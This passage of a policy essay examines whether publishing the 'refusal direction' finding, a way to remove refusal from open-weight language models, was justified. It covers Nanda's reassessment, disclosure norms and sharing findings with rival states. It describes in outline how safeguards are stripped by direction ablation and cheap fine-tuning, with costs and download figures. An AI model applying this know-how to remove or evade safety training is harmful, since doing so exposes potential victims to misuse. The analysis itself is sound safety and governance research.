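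Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought this criticism went too far. He argued that finding a feature for Arabic text while looking for anything interpretable is weak evidence, because the researcher could have reported whatever turned up. The refusal team, however, had chosen from a fairly small set of practically important behaviours and done something interesting with one of them. Shah agreed that the team had not yet beaten well-tuned alternatives, but thought the result should at least count against the suspicion that interpretability only finds things where it is easy to look. The critic conceded that this made the results slightly better.

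Nanda replied that a cheaper way to remove safeguards than fine-tuning was "a real result (albeit the opposite of useful)", but wanted more careful comparisons before claiming with confidence that the method was cheaper. Nanda did not think it achieved anything that fine-tuning could not, though it would probably have an advantage where computing power or memory was limited. Even a method slightly worse than fine-tuning would count as a partial success, Nanda thought, because earlier interpretability work had produced nothing comparable. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, Arditi and colleagues made the stronger claim that the method is simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning. Another participant argued that if better methods already existed, users would have shown little interest in a Llama-3 stripped of its safeguards, but they had been interested. The critic called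 this reasonable and promised to think about it. Nanda later argued similarly that if people chose the technique over fine-tuning, it must be better by some measure.

This answer makes the ethics section's claim of "no new risk" harder to defend. If the method's popularity shows that it beat fine-tuning, then it gave people who remove safeguards from models something they did not have before. Both claims can be true only if the method was convenient enough to be popular but made little difference to what people could get hold of.

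The scientific case doesn't really depend on the comparison with fine-tuning, though. The suppression and addition tests are good evidence that the direction affects refusal, even if another technique removes refusals more cheaply. A successful intervention cannot show that the explanation behind it is complete, and Joad and colleagues later found this explanation incomplete.

### Nanda's reassessment

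Nanda returned to the question in a long comment under *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, probably in December 2025 or early 2026. (The comment mentions a turn towards "pragmatic interpretability", the subject of a post by Nanda and others on 1 December 2025. It also counts about 5,000 altered models on one hosting site, fewer than Michigan Public reported in May 2026.)

The team discussed the risks before publishing, and Nanda thought that publication was "clearly fine". Anyone who really wanted a model stripped of its safeguards would fine-tune one. Only one person needs to care enough to make such a model, because everyone else can then copy it as easily as any other file.

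Nanda now wrote that he "was wrong on that one" because "there was real demand". Three of the altered models had more than 100,000 downloads each. He guessed that the method caught on because it was easier than fine-tuning and needed less computing power, which matters a great deal to people who have little of it, and because others had written good software and tutorials for it.

Nanda still believed that stripped models would have been available without the paper and that it had made no big difference. The argument about copying partly supports that belief, since one stripped version of a model is enough for everyone who wants it. But developers keep releasing new models, and someone has to strip each one. A cheaper method could lead people to strip more models, and sooner after release, even if a few stripped models would always have been available.

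Nanda was also unsure whether the paper had brought the benefits the team originally hoped for. It had probably made people more aware of how fragile the safeguards of open-weight models are, but Nanda did not know whether this had led to any change. In the comment, Nanda praised a later Meta paper on guarding against the technique, so the finding did prompt some defensive work.

Nanda thought the paper's largest effect was on research. It had more than 400 citations, and for a while people often named it when Nanda asked what had drawn them into interpretability. It had inspired at least some work inside all the leading AI companies. This surprised Nanda, who had not considered the paper a big deal and had thought it was already widely accepted that most concepts correspond to single directions. The direction had been a fallback, but Nanda guessed that it caught people's imagination because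 it clearly showed that interpretability could do something hard to fake.

The justification for publishing had changed. In April 2024 the researchers defended publication mainly by what it would teach people about safety training. In hindsight, Nanda valued it mostly for its effect on the research field, which the original ethics section had not mentioned. Nanda supervised the paper and is not a neutral judge of it. That makes the admission about demand more credible, because it counts against the decision to publish. The claim that stripped models would have existed anyway supports that decision, but Nanda gave no figures for it.

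### Why publish interpretability work at all

Since at least 2023, interpretability researchers had been debating whether to publish their findings, mostly out of concern that a better understanding of models would help companies build more powerful ones. The arguments for openness in that debate also apply to the refusal direction.

One argument for publishing is that far more people work on making models more capable than on understanding them, so a published interpretability result should help that field more, relative to its size, than it helps capabilities research. Publishing may also help interpretability recruit. Academics and doctoral students have to publish, and many of those with the skills for interpretability could just as easily work on capabilities. More of them may choose interpretability if it is visible and respected. Newcomers will find it hard to learn the field, or to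 see why they should join it, if its best results circulate privately. Nanda's account of how people came to interpretability is anecdotal, but it fits the recruitment argument.

Openness also lets outsiders check the work. Much of what researchers now know about the limits of the refusal direction came from other groups, who could study it because both the method and the models were public. A few chosen readers might have found some of these limits, but probably more slowly.

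Supporters of openness argue that it also speeds up the development of interpretability tools, which they compare to the free software libraries on which most AI research runs. Thousands of people improved those libraries by using them, reporting problems and fixing small faults. One participant in the debate would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if it meant that anyone could easily examine a model's internal workings.

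The usual objection is that a deep understanding of neural networks would be useful for almost anything, including building more dangerous ones. This objection is weaker for the refusal direction, which can be used to make a model willing to help but not to give it new knowledge or skill. Misuse is the more serious concern, because the general arguments for openness support publishing interpretability research as a rule but don't show that every paper has to include everything the researchers know. The team could have reported the direction and the experiments on it while leaving out the permanent change to a model's weights.

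An obvious reply is that this would have gained very little time, since the post says that the finding "naturally gives rise to" the change, and a competent reader could have worked it out. Nanda had argued more broadly in the earlier debate that if a result is too harmful to publish, the researchers should probably have worked on something else. But researchers do not always know beforehand what they will find; this team, for example, was looking for a circuit.

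### Evidence and value judgements

Several of the premises can be tested. Researchers can compare the cost of removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning and by the newer method. They can count the models with safeguards removed before and after April 2024, see how soon these follow each new release, and check how well they work. They should also be able to find out whether the finding changed any developer's or government's decision about open weights, and whether it led to safeguards that are harder to remove. The claim about what would have happened without the paper is harder to test, but the trend in the number of such models before publication would be a useful guide.

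Other parts of the case are value judgements. The commenter who regards refusals as censorship might welcome many of the stripped models, while someone worried about biological weapons would consider the same models harmful. People also disagree about how far researchers are responsible for software that strangers build on their work, and about who should bear the burden of proof when the evidence is thin. Even the paper's claim that the method did not "substantially" alter the risk is partly a value judgement, because counting models or downloads can't settle how large a risk to potential victims is substantial. Those victims would mostly be people who had never heard of the paper, while the benefits went largely to researchers and to people who wanted fewer refusals.

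## The case for limiting who sees such findings

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (April 2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan recommended limited circulation for some interpretability work, starting with a few trusted people and organisations. This was a year before the refusal direction became public. They worried that certain findings would do more to help companies build more capable models quickly than to help with alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They did not think a general rule was possible, so researchers would have to compare the two effects for each finding and decide on that basis how widely to circulate it.

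Hobbhahn and Chan saw three ways interpretability could speed up capabilities. A researcher might discover something that directly improves a model, though they knew of no such case. A finding might give other people ideas, and they knew of two capabilities papers for which an Anthropic interpretability result was a core motivation. Better tools might also let engineers test changes more quickly. Interpretability had done little to speed up capabilities so far, but this did not reassure them much, because it had not done much for alignment either and they expected its usefulness for both to grow together. They also expected a few findings to do most of the good and most of the harm, so a series of harmless publications would be poor evidence that the next one would be harmless.

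They proposed sharing findings in stages, with a larger audience at each. A researcher would first send a private document to a small circle, then post on a forum where many readers care about alignment, then release a public preprint, and finally publish at a major conference. Each stage reaches more people, but a smaller share of them care about safety. Fundamental insights into how networks work should start with the small circle, while another example of a known effect could go straight to a major conference. Arditi and colleagues later used all three public stages.

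In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, supported interpretability research. He guessed that it was not close to insights that would greatly improve models, and thought the field needed to grow, which secrecy would hinder. But he expected that if interpretability became good enough to matter for safety, it would first lead to serious gains in capability, and researchers would have to stop sharing their findings publicly before that point. They could still share freely within a network across several organisations, whose members had promised not to use what they learned to build more powerful systems. Soares admitted that this would slow research, and had no good solution to offer.

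The AI company Conjecture had a working scheme of this kind. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* requires staff to label every project secret, private or public. Only selected individuals may learn about a secret project, and only selected groups may learn about a private one. The policy targets insights that would speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or surpass people at nearly all intellectual work.

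### A different danger

Hobbhahn and Chan, Soares, and Conjecture were worried about faster progress in AI capabilities, whereas the main danger of the refusal direction is misuse of models that already exist. To cover misuse, Hobbhahn and Chan's test would have to compare how much a finding helps people who build safeguards with how much it helps people who remove them.

Soares wanted to keep insights from people who would use them to build stronger models, many of whom work at AI companies. But engineers at those companies would have to repair refusal, so limiting findings to prevent misuse means still sharing them with those engineers. It means withholding them from people who download models and alter them, most of whom probably wait for somebody to turn a paper into software.

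The danger of misuse depends on how much harm the best downloadable model could help someone do. That can grow with each release even if nobody learns anything more about refusal, so a finding that was fairly safe to publish in 2024 might be much less safe a few years later, and nobody could withdraw it. Soares, by contrast, thought secrecy would become necessary when interpretability became powerful.

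In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that methods of aligning a model are also methods of controlling it, and that they work for whoever holds the weights, including a thief or the user of an open release. Their subject is AGI, but they think the same problem might exist in milder form today. They want technical papers on alignment to include a short assessment of whether the method would help people misuse AI, much like the ethics section that Arditi and colleagues wrote. Ball and Hackemann (2026) point out in *Position* that refusal training can also serve censors, so people will not always agree on what counts as misuse.

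### Who gains from publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) had already set out a more detailed test for misuse, based on the conditions under which publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. In February 2019 OpenAI had announced GPT-2, an early language model, but held back its larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed their arguments from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments applied to AI. Their test deliberately leaves out every other benefit of science, so it would not count the newcomers whom the refusal paper drew into interpretability.

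Publication matters less if attackers would discover the finding themselves or get it from one another anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging this by the most capable attackers. A state might employ people who could make the discovery, but many other attackers could not make it themselves. Sharing among attackers matters a great deal for the refusal direction, though, because once one person has removed a model's safeguards, everyone else who wants such a model can use that one, as Nanda pointed out.

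Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should not justify publishing a finding by saying that another group would soon publish it or that earlier papers had already revealed most of it. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to take. Otherwise every team can truthfully say that its own paper adds little, while the field as a whole reveals a great deal. This argument directly challenges Arditi and colleagues, who based their claim of "no new risk" on earlier papers about fine-tuning. It works better against predictions about future papers than against papers that already exist. A field-wide rule could have kept the fine-tuning results private, but once they were published, a team that withheld a similar finding would have protected little, because attackers could already do most of what it made possible.

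Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe say that publication has the greatest effect on people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. If, on a scale from 0 to 10, discovering the refusal direction takes a skill of 8 and applying it from the paper takes 5, publication makes a difference to people with skills between 5 and 8. If somebody then writes software that a person with a skill of 2 can run, the zone widens to between 2 and 8 and probably includes far more people. Shevlane and Dafoe expected this, noting that a paper without code often prompts further work that makes the finding easier to apply. The software and tutorials that Nanda later credited for the method's popularity fit that prediction well.

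A warning helps defenders only if they did not already know of the problem. The fine-tuning papers had already exposed the problem with refusal, so defenders stood to gain mainly the explanation for it. A large company with its own interpretability team might have found that explanation without help, but a small developer of open-weight models probably would not have, and so stood to learn the most.

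Defenders also need a solution that works and a way to deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a weakness is built into the foundations of a system or whether a fairly superficial change would remove it. In April 2024 nobody knew which was true of refusal, but it was clearer where a solution could be delivered. The developer of a closed model can change it centrally, and outsiders cannot reach its activations to suppress anything. The finding therefore gave defenders of closed models more direct help than attackers, while attackers got more direct help with models that people had already downloaded. Which side it would help more with future open-weight models depended on whether anyone could find a better way to train them.

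Society can sometimes defend itself against the misuse of a model that cannot be secured. But Shevlane and Dafoe thought that this would often be difficult with AI, because misuse exploits habits that people have good reasons to keep. In their example, criminals committed fraud by imitating a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People cannot easily stop trusting familiar voices, and knowing how refusal works inside a model would not help them detect a false one. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. Their conclusion concerns AI research in general, and for the refusal direction some of the conditions support publishing while others support withholding.

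### The comparison with software flaws

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before publishing it. According to Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, the two sides often agree on a timetable, and the public announcement tells users how to protect themselves. Early warning matters because attackers can act soon after a flaw is published. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had exploited more than half of the widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure.

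Warning affected companies before publishing a flaw can work for AI. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that extracts hidden information from closed models through their public services. The researchers published only after they had worked with the affected companies to put protections in place and sent advance copies of the paper to others who might be vulnerable. This was possible because the companies ran the models themselves.

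Shevlane and Dafoe say disclosure suits ordinary software because programmers can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. They contrast this with a weakness in mechanical locks that a computer security researcher published in 2003. In many large buildings, a person with one ordinary key could work out the master key that opened every door. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's lock system, and angry locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

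Downloaded models are a harder case than locks. Building owners have a strong reason to change vulnerable locks, and software users have a strong reason to install security updates, because they are the likely victims of an attack. With a stripped model, the person who removed the safeguard is the one who would have to install the fix, so even a perfect fix, released free on the same day, would go unused by the people it was meant to stop.

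There is also no single maker to inform. The 2024 experiments alone covered four companies' models, and any other developer that trained refusal in a similar way might have had the same weakness. Lent and colleagues discuss what to do when no maker can respond to a flaw, using the example of a medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Publishing the flaw respects the patients' right to know, but it also frightens them about something they can't fix. In such cases security researchers sometimes tell only an emergency response team or another trusted community. Patients with a faulty implant can at least take the warning to a doctor, but people who will be harmed through a model with its safeguards removed usually don't know that they will be.

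### Between publishing and withholding

Researchers can share part of a finding, or share it with only some people. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) breaks the decision into content, timing and distribution, and researchers can combine different choices on each. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already suggested sharing some results only with organisations that met set criteria, such as good information security.

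Shevlane and Dafoe divide what a team can publish into basic insights, detailed results, code, data, trained models and easy-to-use tools. A team could announce that one direction largely controls refusal and publish the measurements, but keep back working code. Developers would learn that their safeguard was weak, and less skilled attackers would have to wait for someone else to write the code, though the wait may be short. After OpenAI held back the larger GPT-2 models, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that partial publication was futile. Their release showed at least that partial publication could fail once a capable person was willing to publish the missing part. Far more people could turn a clear description of the refusal direction into a program than could have trained GPT-2 in 2019, so withholding the code would probably have caused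 a shorter delay.

Researchers can also try to make a release help defenders more than attackers by publishing protective tools with the finding. In principle, the refusal paper could have come with a detector like the one that Zhao and colleagues later built from the harmfulness signal. A detector would help a company that runs its own service, but anyone with a downloaded copy of the model can leave the detector out. Detectors can also help attackers, who can test their methods against them. In experiments with Grover, a model that wrote fake news for research, articles that had passed its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector trained on many of them.

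The value of a delay depends on what developers do in the meantime. The Grover team gave the larger model to researchers who asked by email and released it to everyone several months later. A similar delay in publishing the refusal findings might have let a developer test a forthcoming model and perhaps postpone its release. However, Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and found that the field had not widely adopted responsible disclosure, in which researchers notify developers before publishing.

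### Disclosure policies in 2025 and 2026

Most formal disclosure policies are written for systems that somebody can fix. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws it finds in other people's software, but not discoveries about how models refuse. Under the NeurIPS code of ethics (2026), authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. They should also supply enough information for others to reproduce their results, which makes it difficult to announce a weakness at the conference while keeping the method private.

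Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run reward programmes for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements that can stop them from discussing a jailbreak even after it is fixed. Anthropic's newer channel for cyberattack jailbreaks lets anyone submit a report without signing such an agreement, tell other affected companies and publish after agreeing a date. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Meta's exclusion is a problem here because the refusal experiments included several of its models.

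Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI welcomed the reward programmes in September 2025. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they listed how public such programmes should be as one of the questions for further research.

The closest fit is FLARE-AI, which Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre announced in July 2026 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It accepts reports about any general-purpose AI system and is meant to send each report to every developer affected, which would suit a weakness that many models share. Experts at Carnegie Mellon University's long-established centre for coordinating software disclosure will review some of the reports and arrange disclosure where they think it justified. At its launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.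 Even a finished version would mainly solve the problem of whom to tell, and would not settle whether to publish a finding when the developers have no fix.

### Rediscovery, silence and leaks

Opponents of limited circulation reply that simple results do not stay secret. A second group independently found the flaw described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* at about the same time, and the paper's impact statement says malicious actors were likely to find it too. The refusal direction is also simple, since it is computed by subtracting one average from another. If someone else would have published within a few months, secrecy could have delayed publication only by those months. That delay might still be worthwhile if developers already had a fix to apply, but much less so if nobody had invented one yet.

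Secrecy also leaves defenders unaware of weaknesses. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026), on a weakness in a newer type of language model, defends publication on the ground that determined adversaries could find the weakness anyway while developers remained unaware of it. Private notice meets this objection only if the recipient reads it and acts. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of harmful requests, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to ignore such reports, because a record that they knew of a danger could help to prove negligence. A researcher who has promised silence has little leverage over a company that does nothing. Coordinated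 disclosure in software avoids this problem by setting a date after which the finding becomes public whether or not the maker has acted.

The remaining difficulty is that a secret becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. Conjecture gives this reason for its own restrictions, observing that "trust does not scale". It could limit a project to a few of its own employees, but a group that was useful against misuse would need staff at every company that releases open-weight models, along with outside researchers able to work on a fix. Although code can stay on a protected server, a member of the group could reveal the refusal direction in one sentence, and a competent listener could work out much of the rest.

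## The case for sharing selected findings with rival states

To repair refusal in open-weight models, a group would need members from the Chinese companies that make many of the most popular ones. If trusted American researchers kept a finding from those companies, many Americans would be using models whose developers had never heard of the problem. Some people therefore want to share certain safety findings with rival companies and governments, not just among a limited group of researchers.

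The proposal is to share only some findings, depending on the kind of risk involved. Some dangers threaten both countries no matter which of them built the model. A powerful system might cause an accident that spreads across borders, or a terrorist group might use a model it had downloaded. Each country has an interest in the other's safeguards against such dangers. But a country has little reason to help a rival's systems work better if the danger is that the rival will use AI against it, for example in a war. Many safety findings could affect both kinds of danger, so the case for sharing depends heavily on the particular finding.

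Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the risks of working with a rival depend on the area of research. Their comparison of four areas offers a way to choose which technical findings to share.

### Why rivals cooperate at all

Rivals have cooperated on sensitive technologies before, for several reasons. Some dangers are too much for one country to manage. The United States and China, for example, have agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. Other arrangements make each side easier to predict, such as the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed aircraft with agreed sensors over one another's territory. Countries also cooperate to share costs, as they do on the International Space Station. A country that leads in some technology may also give part of it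 away because it will be safer if its rival has it too, and this reason comes closest to the case for sharing a safety finding.

American and Chinese researchers already work together more than researchers from any other two countries. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest collaborator with American researchers, although most American work on AI safety has no foreign co-authors. Companies have cooperated too. Microsoft set up a research institute in China in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, which developed the Yi models. In 2015 a team at the institute introduced a network design that greatly advanced the field. Such foreign ventures also significantly boosted China's technology industry, which worries critics of cooperation.

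Governments had done much less by the time the paper appeared. AI first appeared on the agenda of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents in 2023, and officials from the two countries held talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Universities and companies have rules for working with foreign partners. A university may ask whether a partner has military links or appears on a sanctions list, and whether anyone could misuse the research. But few of these rules address what is distinctive about a given technology, and Bucknall and colleagues wanted to fill that gap for AI safety.

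### The four risks

Joint safety research might advance the frontier of what AI systems can do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes models more useful as well as better behaved. If a joint project has this effect, dangerous abilities may arrive sooner for everyone. The researchers point out that this could be a reason not to do the work, even without a partner.

Sharing a finding might also advance the rival in particular. Suppose the leading country's models score 10 on a capability scale and the rival's score 7. A joint discovery that adds 1 to both scores moves the frontier to 11 and leaves the lead at 3. If the leader instead explains something it already knew and the rival gains 2, the frontier stays at 10 but the lead shrinks to 1. A government that cares mostly about its lead will worry more about the explanation, while someone who fears powerful AI in anyone's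 hands will worry more about the discovery.

Cooperation can expose sensitive information about things other than AI. To estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a country's computer networks, researchers may need detailed knowledge of those networks, and a foreign partner on the project would gain that knowledge too.

The fourth risk is that working together gives a partner chances to do harm. The partner could hide a backdoor (a secret means of access) in software that both countries use, or use shared computers for something dangerous.

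### Four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues chose four areas in which countries had begun to cooperate or in which prominent voices had called for it. They rated each area's risks as minimal, moderate or in between:

| Area | Advancing the frontier | Advancing the rival | Exposing sensitive information | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
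| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking claims about AI systems, such as a country's declaration of how much computing power it used to train a model. This area did well because the two sides can agree beforehand what to check, as they agree on the sensors for an Open Skies flight. The remaining risks are mostly practical. An inspector in a data centre may see how the owners guard it, and anyone who helps design the checking mechanism could build in a way to cheat. The researchers suggest developing such mechanisms in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Much of this work is at an early stage. For example, methods for proving mathematically that a system meets a specification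 do not yet work on language models.

Protocols are written procedures and standards. They include a common definition of an AI incident, the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, and standards for protecting a model's weights from theft. The researchers also include scientific reviews, such as the first international report on AI safety, which the United States and China both contributed to. Protocols had the lowest ratings because they put into writing what all the parties already know. Their main weakness is that governments and companies sometimes bend international standards to suit themselves. Chinese organisations have done so, but the researchers regard these cases as exceptions.

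Infrastructure includes computers and software for safety research. A computing centre that can run large safety experiments could also help develop a dangerous system, although a partner would find it harder to hide such work on shared machines. Infrastructure also includes cooperation on testing safeguards, the systems that monitor and control a model. According to the paper, this is less risky than testing the models themselves.

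Evaluations test what a model can do or how safely it behaves. To measure a dangerous ability properly, testers need to get the best performance they can from the model, and their techniques for doing so may help a rival improve its own models. The researchers give the example of telling a model to think step by step. This is useful in testing, but it also improved performance on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their models' standing instructions. Tests concerning biological weapons or cyberattacks can also reveal a good deal of specialist knowledge. Tests for false or biased content are much safer to share.

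The researchers thus rated verification and protocols as the least risky areas for cooperation, based on their own judgement. They left the benefits of cooperating in each area for later work. They also say that countries should not altogether avoid cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations.

These ratings are also hard to use for deciding which findings to share. Protocols look safe largely because nobody learns anything new from them. A finding is worth sharing only if the rival doesn't already have it, so almost any useful finding will look riskier than a protocol. A government that chose the lowest-risk options would share mostly what its rival already knew.

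Interpretability was not among the four areas the paper rated, so any assessment of the refusal direction against the four risks is an inference from the framework rather than one of the paper's ratings. The framework may also miss something important in this case, because it mostly covers what a rival might gain or do, while much of the danger from the refusal direction comes from private individuals with a downloaded model.

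### The nuclear locks

Bucknall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent for sharing safety technology with an enemy. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries stood to gain from preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons themselves.

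RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American policy research organisation, also says that the United States shared the technology even with its main rival, to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. It adds that earlier dealings between the two countries helped. The United States had less contact with China and Pakistan, which hindered sharing with them even though other circumstances tended to favour it. RAND concludes that American and Chinese specialists might need to start talking about AI well before they have anything important to share.

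A safeguard can also make people more willing to use the thing it protects. American officials feared that if Pakistan had better control over its weapons, it would feel able to keep them closer to readiness for launch, which would raise the overall risk.

The episode is good evidence that a country can give its enemy a safeguard without giving away much else. It is weaker evidence that sharing the designs made anyone safer, because neither account describes what Soviet engineers did with them.

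A Soviet weapon fired by a rogue officer could have started a war with the United States, so Americans benefited from the locks on Soviet weapons. AI is similar in one important respect, because each country gains if the other's models are harder to misuse, even while their companies compete. A criminal in Ohio can use a Chinese model to attack a local hospital, and American models create the same risk in China.

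But the locks were meant for warheads that stayed in a government's custody. Someone who learned how a lock worked still had to get hold of a warhead to use that knowledge. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so explaining how its refusal works helps people remove it as well as repair it.

The Americans were also offering a safeguard that worked, while the refusal direction, as of April 2024, was closer to a description of a weakness. A method that made refusal much harder to remove would be more like the locks, so the precedent supports sharing such a method more strongly than it supports sharing a description of the weakness.

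### The objection that cooperation helps the rival

Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that some people see cooperation on AI as an unacceptable risk to national security. The most general form of this objection is that a safer system is also more useful, so whatever helps a rival make its AI safe also helps it compete, and that choosing the topic carefully only reduces the damage.

A RAND commentary supplies much of the argument against sharing, though it does not reject all cooperation. It notes that developers can use human feedback to train a model towards freedom and equality or towards the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. A test of whether a model can assist with cyberattacks could also help someone train a model to carry them out. The commentary compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which could let Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". More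 reliable AI is more likely to end up in important military systems, where it could make China a stronger competitor or fail and start a crisis.

Interpretability discoveries have in a few cases inspired changes to the basic design of AI systems that made them more efficient. These designs were no safer, but they were easier to use for developers with fewer resources, such as Chinese companies that cannot freely buy advanced American chips. Hobbhahn and Chan proposed limited circulation with this kind of case in mind, but a few cases don't show that every interpretability finding helps a rival build better models.

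One reply is that China has many skilled researchers, who would discover most of the same things before long. RAND accepts some truth in this, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if progress at the leading companies becomes much faster. The reply is therefore weakest for findings that make models more capable, since that is where a short lead could be valuable. If a finding only made models harder to misuse, the country that kept it secret would gain little from the delay, and would meanwhile be exposed to the rival's less secure models.

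RAND concludes that the United States may do better to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss matters such as risk management and incident reporting. It thinks Americans could learn something from these discussions, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. But it admits that some nontechnical topics could also have the effect of seatbelts and brakes. Anyone who objects to everything that makes a rival's AI more reliable would have to object to these discussions too.

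That seems too strict. The general objection is based on the loss from a rival's improvement and omits the accidents and misuse that would harm both countries. RAND itself includes accidents that could spread beyond China's borders among the dangers. The objection is a stronger reason for caution about findings that improve a rival's systems in general than about a safeguard that mainly protects other people from those systems.

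### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

At a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the steps towards cooperation were important.

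The White House calls the new talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese government calls them the AI Dialogue. The American name does not restrict the talks to systems far beyond human ability. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump wants to replace the term "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Both governments' announcements of the dialogue and the channel, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and do not mention exchanging technical findings.

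On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, and the dialogue would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

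The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As he described it, the understanding is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which concerned nuclear weapons.

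An incident channel falls under what Bucknall and colleagues call protocols, which received the lowest risk ratings. RAND had also recommended incident reporting as a topic. If someone used a stripped model in a serious attack, one government could use the channel to warn the other. Explaining how refusal works inside a model would go well beyond that purpose. The talks on assessing models before deployment could come closer to technical exchange, because they concern evaluations. Even there, the two governments could agree on when a company should test a model without sharing their own testing methods.

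## Whether the finding made safeguards easier to remove

When they published, Arditi and colleagues assumed that anyone who wanted to remove a model's refusals could already do so. If that was true, the paper had little effect on misuse. Otherwise, some people now have models without refusals that they would not have had without the paper, and any harm they do with them counts against its benefits.

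### The cost of removing refusals

Fine-tuning could already remove a model's safeguards cheaply by the autumn of 2023. That October, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, undid the safety training of several open-weight models with one graphics processor and a budget of under $200. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, then refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests and kept its general abilities. The same month, Yang and colleagues, in *Shadow Alignment* (2023), did much the same to eight models from five organisations, including developers in China and the United Arab Emirates. According to Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the *Shadow Alignment* method takes about an hour on a consumer graphics card. A third paper from that October, cited in *Guardrails Under Test*, used a few dollars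 of paid fine-tuning to remove a closed model's safety behaviour.

Arditi and colleagues estimated that their method cost under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. This isn't directly comparable with Lermen and colleagues' budget, which was at most $200 for four models. Any saving also disappeared quickly. In July 2024, three months after the refusal direction became public, *Badllama 3* reported that standard fine-tuning could remove the safeguards from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 45 minutes for under $2.50. The 8-billion-parameter version cost less than 50 cents, or nothing on a free cloud service. The paper estimated that the same job had taken hundreds of hours of processor time in 2022 and tens of hours in 2023.

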